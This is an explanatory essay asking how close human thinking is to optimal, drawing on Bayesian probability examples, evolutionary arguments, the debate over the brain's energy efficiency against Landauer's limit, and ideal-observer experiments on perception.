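# Is human thinking close to the best possible? The evidence from perception, probability reasoning and AI

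## The claim, the counterclaim and what "optimal" means

Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have long asked how close human thinking comes to the best possible. The question is hard to settle because people are very good at some kinds of inference (drawing conclusions from evidence that leaves room for doubt) and poor at others. Recognising a face, for example, is computationally hard. The light reaching the eye from a friend's face changes with the lamp, the angle, the haircut and the mood, and a dark patch could be a beard or a shadow. The visual system has to find the most likely of the vast number of scenes that could have produced the image. It does this in a fraction of a second, and the person feels no effort. Yet most people get some probability problems wrong even when the problem fits on one line and takes only three or four steps of arithmetic.

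Measurements of information flow are another sign of this unevenness. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) compares the rate at which the senses take in information, on the order of gigabits per second, with the rate of human behaviour, about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The ratio is around 100 million, and the paper calls it largely unexplained. It shows how little information deliberate action carries compared with the processing that feeds it. It doesn't measure the quality of thinking, since 10 bits per second could in principle carry excellent conclusions.

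Some writers conclude from the contrast that the human mind is far from the best possible design and that AI can go well beyond it. Others think human intelligence is already near an upper bound. The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that AI progress will eventually level off but sees "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point" (*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, 2026). Good evidence that people are near a bound would provide such an argument, so research on human psychology matters for AI forecasts.

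### Bayes's theorem

Bayesian updating means changing the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, by a rule of probability theory known as Bayes's theorem. The rule uses three quantities. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the theorem reads:

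P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". The term on the bottom, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, and it has two parts because the evidence can turn up whether H is true or false:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

Suppose 1% of the women in a group have a disease. A test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman from the group tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease?

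P(positive) = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99 = 0.008 + 0.095 = 0.103

P(disease | positive) = 0.008 / 0.103 = about 0.078

The answer is about 7.8%, and most people guess far higher when they first see the problem. The answer seems less strange when you count the cases in a whole population. Of 10,000 women, 100 have the disease, and 80 of them test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 healthy women also test positive. So only 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive have the disease.

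The same theorem has a second form that makes the arithmetic shorter. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. In this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive result here, it is 0.80 / 0.096, or about 8.3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives 8.3 to 99, which is a probability of 7.8% again. If the woman also tests positive on a second test whose errors are independent of the first test's, the odds rise by another factor of 8.3 to about 69 to 99, a 41% probability of disease. A negative first result would have had a ratio of 0.20 / 0.904, or about 0.22, and reduced the chance of disease from 1% to roughly 0.2%.

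So each new piece of evidence requires only one multiplication, or one addition if the odds are in logarithms. The work is this small only because someone has already chosen the hypotheses and supplied all the numbers. A scene described by 300 yes-or-no features has 2 to the power of 300 possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no computer could weigh them one at a time. Perception faces problems closer to this kind, so the brain cannot solve them by checking every possibility.

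### Best possible by what standard?

A mind can only be optimal relative to some set of problems. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in the exchange with Alexander that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and not at others, and limited by what it can learn through observation and experiment. A related mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, is that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, an essay on the developer site DEV Community, uses the theorem to argue that human thinking can be excellent only for the sort of problem our ancestors met. The theorem gives this argument less support than it seems to, because the real world presents only a very particular selection of all possible problems, and the theorem allows one mind to beat another on nearly all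 of those.

Even with the task fixed, "the best possible" has at least four meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The most demanding sense of "optimal" is the best possible use of the available information. A standard method in cognitive science is to define the abstract problem that a mental ability solves, work out the ideal solution and compare people with it. Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, traces this method to David Marr, Roger Shepard and John Anderson in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). An ideal observer is a benchmark of this kind, calculated by assuming that all the information in the evidence is used. For the disease test, the ideal observer's answer is 7.8%. Ideal observers still make mistakes, because the evidence may not contain the answer. People disagree about how far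 above the best human forecasters this limit on accuracy lies for world events.

The ideal-observer standard ignores the limits on computation that real systems face, so a second standard is the best that any feasible computation could achieve, on any hardware. The two standards coincide for the disease test, since a pocket calculator can compute the ideal answer, but they differ for large problems. Towell names Solomonoff induction as the theoretical optimum for learning from experience. It is a mathematical recipe that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, and no computer can carry it out exactly. Nobody knows the feasible limit for most interesting tasks, because it depends partly on algorithms that no one has found yet.

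Brains work under much tighter limits than computers in general, so a third standard is the best a brain could do with its energy and tissue. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's resting calories, and 65% in newborns. Communication between cells takes 80% of the energy used by the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told the magazine that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, argues that white matter, the brain's long-range cabling, grows disproportionately as brains get larger, so a bigger brain has to devote a growing share of its tissue to connections. Wack also cites a rule for the density of ion channels, the tiny gates that let a nerve cell fire, which holds in nine of ten mammal species, with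 humans the exception. Human neurons have fewer channels than the rule predicts, and Wack takes this as a saving that frees resources for long-range connections. The article is a perspective piece, and the step from fewer channels to a better-connected brain is an interpretation.

Griffiths adds limits that have less to do with calories. A person has well under a million hours to learn in, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. Machines need not share any of these limits, and Griffiths illustrates the difference with the Rubik's cube. Computers have shown that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions are stored in a huge lookup table and show little pattern. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, working through intermediate goals such as finishing one side, and their whole method fits in a short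 booklet. They use far more moves than necessary, but their method may be very hard to improve on for a solver with a human memory.

The last standard is reproduction. Neiblum (2026), in *Sciencing With a Primate Brain*, points out that the brain evolved for survival and reproduction, a goal related to knowing the truth but different from it. Suppose ignoring a lion is a thousand times worse for an animal than the effort of running from a rustle in the grass. The animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above one in a thousand, even though it would score very badly if judged by how often there really was a lion. It also doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 10%, since it should run either way, and circuits for telling the two apart would use energy without changing what it does.

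Each step from the information standard to feasible computation and then to brain tissue adds a constraint, so the best achievable accuracy can stay the same or fall but never rise. A brain could therefore do as well as its energy and tissue allow and still be far below the limit of feasible computation, which is the limit that applies to a machine. The person who answers "80%" to the disease problem is far from the ideal observer and from what a calculator can do. Whether that person is far from what a brain could do depends on how much tissue a better answer would take. The reproduction standard changes what counts as success. Few of our ancestors met a problem with percentages in it, so the ability to solve this one can hardly have affected how many children they had.

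### The argument for suboptimality

The contrast between perception and probability sums supports an argument that the human mind falls short. It runs as follows:

1. The brain solves hard inference problems in seeing, hearing and moving, where it has dedicated machinery.
2. Updating one probability on one piece of evidence takes far less computation than those problems do.
3. People nevertheless do it badly and learn it slowly, and when they succeed it is through slow, deliberate reasoning, which writers often describe as verbal.
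4. The task is therefore not too hard for the brain. What people lack is the machinery for it.
5. A mind like ours that did have the machinery would reason better, so ours is not the best possible design.

Several writers have made parts of this argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the closest in form. He observed that human talents depend on specialised circuits as well as general processing power, and inferred that there could be useful talents no human has, because no human has the circuits for them. His evidence came from other animals and from people with narrow cognitive deficits, not from probability problems. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on the book, suggested listing such "feasible but non-realized cognitive talents" as a research project.

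The contrast between deep perception and shallow reasoning goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving but very little time for abstract thought. In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay on the website Edge written after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Moravec called computers "shallow bowls" beside the sensory and mental depths under ordinary human thought. Progress in AI has made that description of computers outdated, but his account of the human mind does not depend on it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important but is inadequate. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. The age of an ability is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to the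 best possible, which matters because the argument assumes that abilities that evolved long ago work well.

Towell similarly divides the mind into a large unconscious "pattern engine" that recognises faces and catches balls and a small conscious bottleneck that holds about seven items at once. Towell thinks notes on paper do not widen the bottleneck, because someone with 500 variables in a notebook still has to relate them a few at a time. This argument is based on working memory and does not use Bayes's theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gives the broadest version of the conclusion. *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) draws a scale of intelligence on which the distance from "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny next to the range of possible minds. The scale illustrates Yudkowsky's belief about that range and is not based on measurements. The version centred on Bayesian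 updating combines these parts, and none of the four should be credited with all of it.

Experiments can check the first three premises. The fourth is an inference, and another explanation is possible. The brain may have the machinery but be unable to use it on numbers from a page. Someone who runs to the right spot to catch a ball has in some sense solved for its flight, but cannot call on the same circuits in a physics exam. The second premise is also open to question, because a computation that is small on paper may not be small for a brain. A chip can easily multiply two six-digit numbers, but a person who has to keep the digits in mind will struggle.

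How much the fifth premise proves depends on the standard. If the standard is the ideal observer, people's errors are enough to establish the conclusion, and the pocket calculator shows that it also holds for feasible computation. If the standard is the best that a brain with limited energy and tissue could do, the argument also requires that the missing machinery use little enough of both that it would not crowd out something more useful. If the standard is reproduction, the argument requires that people who updated their beliefs well left more surviving children. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that some better design exists. It doesn't establish the size of the headroom, meaning the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible, which a forecast about AI depends on.

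The opposing view is that the mind already makes close to the best use of its information, time and energy, and that its mistakes on probability problems are a minor drawback of methods that work well almost everywhere else. On this view, more intelligence would add little, and machines would outdo people mainly through speed, memory and recall. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making an already round ball rounder.

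## How close evolution could have brought the brain to the best design

Evolution produced the human brain, and the laws of physics limit what any brain or computer can do. Researchers can use both facts to estimate how close the brain is to the best design without testing anyone's thinking. Psychologists and philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from how evolution works. In the 2020s, a more technical debate began over how the brain's energy use compares with the minimum that computation requires.

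### Why evolution might have fallen short

Natural selection favours a change only if it helps its carriers at once, so it can rarely pass through a worse design on the way to a better one. It also has to build on parts that already exist. The vertebrate eye is a standard example. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which gives vertebrates a blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind these cells, so it has no blind spot, but vertebrates could evolve that arrangement only through a series of intermediate eyes that would probably work badly.

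The psychologist Gary Marcus applied this reasoning to the mind in *Kluge* (2008), named after the engineer's word for a clumsy fix that works well enough. His main example is memory. A computer stores each item at a known address and can fetch it exactly, but people rely on cues, so they confuse similar events and forget where they parked today because they remember yesterday's spot so well. Marcus traced some errors of reasoning to this reliance on cues. People weighing a belief more easily recall examples that fit it than examples that don't, which gives them a biased sample of the evidence.

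However, what looks like bad design may not be. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell, an engineer and entrepreneur who thinks biology is generally efficient, cites research which found that the backward retina works at least as well as the other kind. Memory by cues also has an advantage, since it can find something useful when the person doesn't know what to look for. Marcus's examples make it likely that better designs exist, but they don't show how much better those designs would be or whether the improvement would be worth the extra tissue.

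Selection is also slow, and chance often overrides it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that if a new mutation gives its carriers a small advantage s in the number of surviving children, its chance of ever spreading to the whole population is only about 2s. A mutation worth 1% therefore dies out 98 times in 100. If it does spread, the process takes roughly

t = 2 × ln(2N) / s generations

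where N is the size of the breeding population and ln is the natural logarithm. With s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, a common estimate for our ancestors, this is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and mathematicians have had a theory of probability since the 1650s, some 15 generations ago. Traits that depend on many genes can change faster, because the useful variants are already in the population and only have to become more common. Even so, 15 generations is far too few for selection to have fitted the brain to percentages. Judging uncertain evidence without numbers is a much older skill, and lack of time can't explain failures there so easily.

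Another argument is that if our ancestors built a technological civilisation as soon as they were clever enough to, people today should be only just clever enough. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". A commenter on Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) made the same point. Cannell agreed that being the first species clever enough is little evidence about the limits of biology, and said that to find those limits, you have to work out the physical limits and measure how far the brain is from them.

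Evolution had more time to improve the human brain than the argument from timing implies. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and its earliest members already had brains about as large as ours, but people have farmed for only about 12,000 years. Our ancestors therefore spent more than 10,000 generations with large brains and no cities, which was long enough for selection to spread several successive improvements. Perhaps the disadvantages of extra intelligence outweighed its benefits during that period. Cannell's explanation of the delay is that the decisive change was language, which let knowledge outlive the person who discovered it and build up over generations. If that is right, the difference between what people and chimpanzees achieve comes largely from shared knowledge, and a brain somewhat better than ours might not produce another jump as large. The argument from timing does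 remove one reason for thinking that our brains are near the best possible design, because the first species to build a civilisation need not have such a brain, but ours could still be close to it.

### Why evolved thinking might be hard to beat

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby took the other side in *Better than Rational* (1994). Economists and psychologists usually judge people's reasoning against logic and probability theory, which apply to any subject. Cosmides and Tooby argued that such general methods are weak in practice, because a method that assumes nothing about its subject has too many possibilities to search. In their view, evolution instead gave people many specialised mechanisms, each with built-in assumptions about one kind of problem. On this account, a child can learn a language from a few years of untidy speech because the child's brain considers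 only a small fraction of the grammars that would fit. They called such mechanisms "better than rational" because the mechanisms solve problems that general-purpose reasoning cannot solve in the time available.

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Typically fewer than a quarter of people get this right. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a mechanism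 for catching cheats. Other psychologists think people just know how permission rules work, or point out that people are testing whether a rule is true in the first puzzle and looking for who is breaking it in the second. Whichever explanation is right, the same person can reason well about one problem and badly about another with the same logical form.

A specialised mechanism can be "better than rational" only in the sense that it can beat a general method. Its built-in assumptions work like a good prior, which gives it information that the general method lacks. No mechanism can beat an ideal observer that has the same information and starting assumptions. A specialised mechanism should also do badly where its assumptions are false or don't apply. The theory therefore predicts near-optimal thinking on ancient problems and plenty of room for improvement on new ones, which include most of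 the work people hope AI will do.

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on human enhancement, turned the respect for evolution into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They meant it for drugs and other ways of enhancing people. Whenever someone proposes an improvement, they ask why evolution hasn't already made it. A proposal deserves more trust if it comes with a good answer, and they describe three kinds:

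- **Changed trade-offs.** The improvement used to cost too much, but conditions have changed. A brain that burned more energy was a danger when food was scarce and is a minor expense in a rich country today.
- **Different values.** People may want something, such as a greater regard for truth, that would have been no help in raising children.
- **Limits on what evolution can do.** The improvement may need materials that cells cannot make, or lie beyond a series of worse designs, or be so recently useful that selection has had no time to act.

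The brain probably lacks machinery for calculating probabilities because numerical probabilities are so recent. It is harder to explain why we did not evolve a better general ability to weigh evidence, which would have been useful to any hunter. Either people are good at this when the evidence comes in a natural form, or the improvement required too many resources or could not have evolved from the brain we had.

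The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig listed some likely drawbacks of greater mental ability in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011). Some affect the rest of the body. A larger head, for instance, makes birth more dangerous. Others are mental, because strengthening one ability can weaken another. Stimulants such as Ritalin tend to help people with poor attention but can worsen the performance of people whose attention was already good, because someone who concentrates too hard on one thing misses others. Too much memory may also do harm. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described a man with an almost limitless memory who struggled with abstract ideas and had trouble recognising faces, because he noticed every change in them.

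These trade-offs make it unlikely that a simple change, such as more memory or more concentration, would make people much cleverer. But they apply to changing one feature while leaving the rest of the brain alone, and an engineer can change several features together. A computer can keep a perfect record in one place and run a system that generalises in another, and its size is not limited by childbirth.

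### Old skills, new skills and Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec noted that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests and draughts, but almost impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by the much longer time that evolution has had to refine seeing and moving. Abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old, and he suspected that it only seems difficult because we do it so poorly. If so, machines could do much better than us at reasoning but only a little better at seeing.

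AI in 2026 partly fits the pattern. The strongest systems can do research-level mathematics and professional programming, while robots in an untidy kitchen are still much less dependable than people. But sight is as old as movement, and machines have already caught up with people at naming objects in photographs. *Brain Efficiency* gives trained people a score of up to 95% on ImageNet, a standard test, counting an answer as right if it is among the first five guesses. AI systems matched that by 2017 and reached about 99% by 2021. Naming objects is only one part of seeing, but Moravec's explanation doesn't show why it should have been one of the first parts that machines mastered. The supply of training material explains the order at least as well. The internet is full of labelled pictures, text and code, but has very few records of the forces in a hand folding a shirt.

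Another objection is that Moravec's paradox has hardly been tested. A proper test would need a representative list of tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. AI researchers have mostly worked on and discussed a much narrower selection. Nobody remarks on tasks that are easy for both, such as telling a black image from a white one, and few people work on tasks that look hopeless for both. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will seem to show Moravec's pattern even if tasks as a whole do not.

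The evolutionary explanation also assumes that seeing and reasoning depend on separate machinery with separate histories, which Cannell rejects. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain made about three times larger and given about three times as long to learn. He thinks one general learning system acquires vision, language and physics, so reasoning uses machinery that evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. How well people perform a skill would then depend much less on how long ago it evolved than on how much they practise it, and people practise seeing all day from birth but might spend only a few hours on probability at school.

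Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, takes a position between this view and Cosmides and Tooby's in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022; AGI is artificial general intelligence). Byrnes thinks that the cortex and several connected regions mostly learn from scratch, while the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many small circuits specified by the genes. Those circuits are crude. The inborn human face detector, for example, seems to respond to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Byrnes doubts that evolution could specify even a proper detector for trees, because the whole genome has only about 25,000 genes. An inborn circuit for something as abstract as Bayesian updating would presumably be even harder to specify, unless updating is already part of how the learning system works.

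### The brain's energy use and Landauer's limit

The distance between the brain and the best design can rarely be quantified from evolutionary arguments, but it can be from energy measurements, at least for hardware. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, a third of what an old 60-watt light bulb uses. Most of this energy goes to signalling. A nerve cell fires by letting charged atoms (ions) flood through its membrane, and it has to pump them out before it can fire properly again. At a synapse, the junction with another cell, the signal releases thousands of molecules that carry the message across a tiny gap, and the cell has to collect or replace those too.

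The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 the least energy that erasing information can take. Before erasure a bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0, so the number of possible states has halved. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow that to happen for free. The computer has to release at least this much heat into its surroundings:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is

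1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

A 20-watt computer that used the minimum possible energy to erase each bit could erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses handle around 10¹⁴ signals per second in total. At 20 watts, that is 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, or about 67 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

That may be less wasteful than it sounds, because a synapse may do much more than erase one bit when a signal arrives. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell thinks the true gap is closer to a factor of ten. Both accept Landauer's formula, but they disagree about what the brain has to use energy for.

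### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

*Brain Efficiency* assumes a power budget of 10 watts, at the low end of the usual estimates. Cannell treats each signal at a synapse as multiplying the strength of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, which is also the basic operation in artificial neural networks. The brain does this in analogue form, using quantities of charge to represent numbers, and small quantities of charge are noisy. Cannell calculates that a synapse must move about 100,000 charged particles to reach 8-bit precision (256 levels), which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.

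Then there is the wiring. Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiny tiles, each about a nanometre long, and charges a minimum amount of energy every time a bit passes from one tile to the next. The result is around 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre for reliable signals, close to the figure for real computer chips. His numbers imply about a billion metres of nerve fibre in the brain, carrying some 10 bits per second each:

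10¹² millimetres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹³ joules = 1 watt

The synapses and wiring together would need at least 1 or 2 watts, so a brain that uses 10 watts is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size.

Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Nerve cells fire at most about 1,000 times per second, a million times slower than a computer chip's clock. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain that ran 1,000 times faster would need 10 kilowatts. One that ran at the speed of a chip would need 10 megawatts and would be hotter than the surface of the sun. With a fixed supply of energy, a designer has to trade the size of a memory against its speed. Cannell argues that a vast, slow memory is better than a small, fast one for a creature that has to remember a lifetime of experience.

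If all this is right, the brain is close to the best that its energy and tissue allow, at least as hardware. Cannell also concluded that if the brain has already achieved most of the possible gains in efficiency, machines that match it will have little room for rapid hardware improvement.

### The replies

The essay drew little technical criticism until April 2023, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was sympathetic to it, offered a prize for checking the physics. In the thread, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, and the posts around it, critics found problems with nearly every part of the energy calculation.

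The wiring estimate held up least well. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil pointed out in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit, and that moving one requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Byrnes agreed in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) and explained why real chips lose so much energy in their wires. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal in a wire would stand out clearly from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is simpler. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so using a voltage 700 times higher than the wire needs loses about 500,000 times more energy. Byrnes listed several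 devices that could in principle avoid this waste, such as tiny mechanical switches, but doubted that manufacturers would make them work at scale soon.

One of Cannell's strongest pieces of evidence for the tile model was the match between his predicted minimum and the losses in real chips. Byrnes's calculation explains this match without a fundamental limit, because standard circuit theory gives losses of about the same size for any chip that uses transistor voltages in its wires.

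The *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) gives the example of a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long, fed with 1 watt of signal. About 0.9 watts turns to heat on the way, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That is less than 10⁻¹⁶ joules per bit per millimetre, under a hundredth of the lower of the two minimums that Cannell had given for wires. Such a cable is too big to fit in a skull or on a chip, but it shows that those minimums are not laws of physics. Gietelink Oldenziel awarded prizes to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and two others, and wrote that the tile model was probably invalid, though many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs still seemed sensible.

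The synapse estimate assumes that multiplication is done with analogue signals, as in the brain. DaemonicSigil noted that physics does not require this. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally means erasing at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy is 16 times Landauer's limit, whereas Cannell's analogue version uses about 300,000 times the limit. At 10 watts, the brain uses about 33 million times the limit for each signal, which is around 100 times Cannell's minimum for a synapse and 2 million times DaemonicSigil's. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is much nearer to the second ratio, so most of the disagreement is about whether to compare the brain only with machines that compute as brains do.

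Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat when they erase it. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, are possible in theory, but hardly anyone is working on them and they may never be practical. He conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" every time. The qualified claim, that engineers will find it hard to beat the brain's energy efficiency with current methods, is more defensible but much less striking.

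One participant in the prize thread objected that Cannell had confused the amount of computation needed to model a synapse with the amount of useful computation the synapse does. A precise simulation of a synapse might need 8-bit multiplication even if thinking could be done with something far simpler. Cannell replied that artificial neural networks also need around 8 bits to learn well. That is evidence about networks of that type, but other designs might need less.

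Physicists whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed for a project on the brain's computing power also seem to judge its efficiency by different standards. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to send about five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert reasons that an organ that uses as much energy as the brain has probably been under strong pressure to save it. Both can be right, because selection could have made the brain about as energy-efficient as salt water and membranes permit and still have left its energy use millions of times above the limit. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* estimated that replacing the salty fluid in the brain's long-range fibres with copper would cut the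 energy per signal by a factor of 12.5, a change that no series of mutations could make. Cannell disputed the figure on the basis of the tile model.

Energy efficiency may not matter much for AI. Another commenter compared brains with birds, which fly further than planes on a given amount of energy. People chose planes because fuel was cheap and they wanted speed. Cannell estimated that electricity and cooling for a brain-sized AI would cost about $2,000 per year. He accepted that energy would not hold back the first such systems, although it would limit how many the world could run. Byrnes said he didn't think the dispute over wires mattered for the risks from AI.

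### From efficient hardware to efficient reasoning

Even if Cannell is right about the hardware, the brain could be running poor software on it, as an excellent computer can run a badly written program. In *Brain Efficiency*, he defends the efficiency of the brain's circuits on ancient tasks, with vision as the main example. People recognise objects in a fraction of a second using slow nerve cells, so the brain can't be taking more than a few dozen steps, and it would be hard to do the job in many fewer. In a footnote, he excludes the methods that people learn and use to discover theories of physics or "think more rationally about investing". In another, he accepts that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

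Cannell extended the argument to software a year later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Neural circuits have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and distant branches of the animal kingdom have arrived at similar solutions. AI researchers tried many approaches, and the one that worked, training large neural networks, resembles evolution's. Because two such different searches led to similar solutions, Cannell thinks a dramatically better method is unlikely to exist.

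Byrnes had already answered an earlier version of this argument in the comments on the first essay. He argued that if brains and artificial networks are about equally efficient at a task, that is only weak evidence that no third method beats both. The two were not found independently, since the inventors of neural networks took the idea from the brain. Evolution also could not have found some methods. Byrnes imagined a way of processing images that needs far fewer operations in total but has to do 1,000 of them one after another. At around 10 milliseconds per step, a brain would take ten seconds to process an image this way, while a chip would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Cannell responded that computing in long sequences wastes energy because the machine must keep fetching data from distant memory. Byrnes granted that this might hold for vision but was less sure about planning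 and reasoning, where a computer could pair a large parallel network with a small, fast sequential processor.

Open Philanthropy imagines someone who wants to know how many bricks a bridge needs and has one old bridge to look at. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not the minimum. Byrnes uses the brain in the same way in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), as an upper bound on the computing power that human-level AI requires.

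Energy limits cannot explain why people answer "80%" to the disease problem. With the probabilities written as odds, the update takes one multiplication, and by Cannell's own account the brain performs about 100 trillion multiplications per second, precisely enough for this problem.

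## Experiments on perception and movement

The argument for suboptimality starts from the premise that the brain solves hard inference problems well in seeing, hearing and moving. To test this premise, psychologists compare people's performance with that of an ideal observer. People come close to the ideal on some simple tasks and fall clearly short on others.

### How to calculate an ideal observer

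Suppose someone watches a faint cloud of drifting dots and has to report whether it is moving left or right. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, list four things needed to calculate the best answer: the likelihood, the prior, the penalty for each kind of mistake, and a decision rule. An ideal observer chooses the answer with the lowest expected penalty.

The likelihood has to allow for noise, because the same dots produce a slightly different response in the brain each time. Researchers usually assume that these responses follow a bell curve. Suppose the average response is +1 to rightward motion and −1 to leftward motion, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. Rightward motion then produces a response of +0.5 about 2.7 times as often as leftward motion does. If the two directions are equally common, the odds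 after a +0.5 response are 2.7 to 1 in favour of right, and the ideal observer answers "right". If the dots move left three times as often, the odds fall to 2.7 to 3 and the best answer is "left". If the directions are equally common but the reward for correctly reporting leftward motion is tripled, the best answer is also "left".

If the directions are equally common, the ideal observer in this example is right 84% of the time. A person with the same noise who also scores 84% is using the information perfectly, even though about one answer in six is wrong. But researchers usually estimate the noise from the person's own performance, so someone with poor eyesight can also match the ideal observer. The comparison measures how well the brain uses the information from the senses, and a machine with a better camera could still be right more often.

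### Combining sight and touch

Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from tasks in which two senses give separate estimates of the same thing. The most accurate combination is an average that gives more weight to the more reliable estimate. Each weight is proportional to the inverse of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation σ:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), and w₂ = 1 − w₁

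The variance of the combined estimate is

σ² = σ₁² × σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose size estimates have a standard deviation of 1 mm by sight and 2 mm by touch. The inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of 4/5 = 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm, so adding touch improves on sight alone even though touch is much less precise. A plain average would have a standard deviation of about 1.12 mm, which is worse than sight alone. The formulas assume that the two senses make independent errors, that the errors follow bell curves, and that no size was more likely than another beforehand.

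The psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the rule in 2002, in an experiment that Rahnev and Denison call a classic. Four people judged which of two virtual ridges, each about 55 mm high, was taller. They saw the ridges as patterns of dots through 3D glasses, and felt them with a finger and thumb through motorised devices that pushed back. Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. By touch, people could reliably tell two ridges apart if their heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of 4% when the image was clear and 20% when it contained the most noise.

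From those measurements, the rule predicts that sight should get a weight of about 0.82 with the clear image and about 0.15 with the noisiest one. To find the weights people used, Ernst and Banks made sight and touch disagree by up to 6 mm about a ridge's height, then looked for the ordinary ridge that seemed equally tall. If sight indicates 58 mm, touch indicates 52 mm and the ridge seems 57 mm tall, then sight has five-sixths of the weight.

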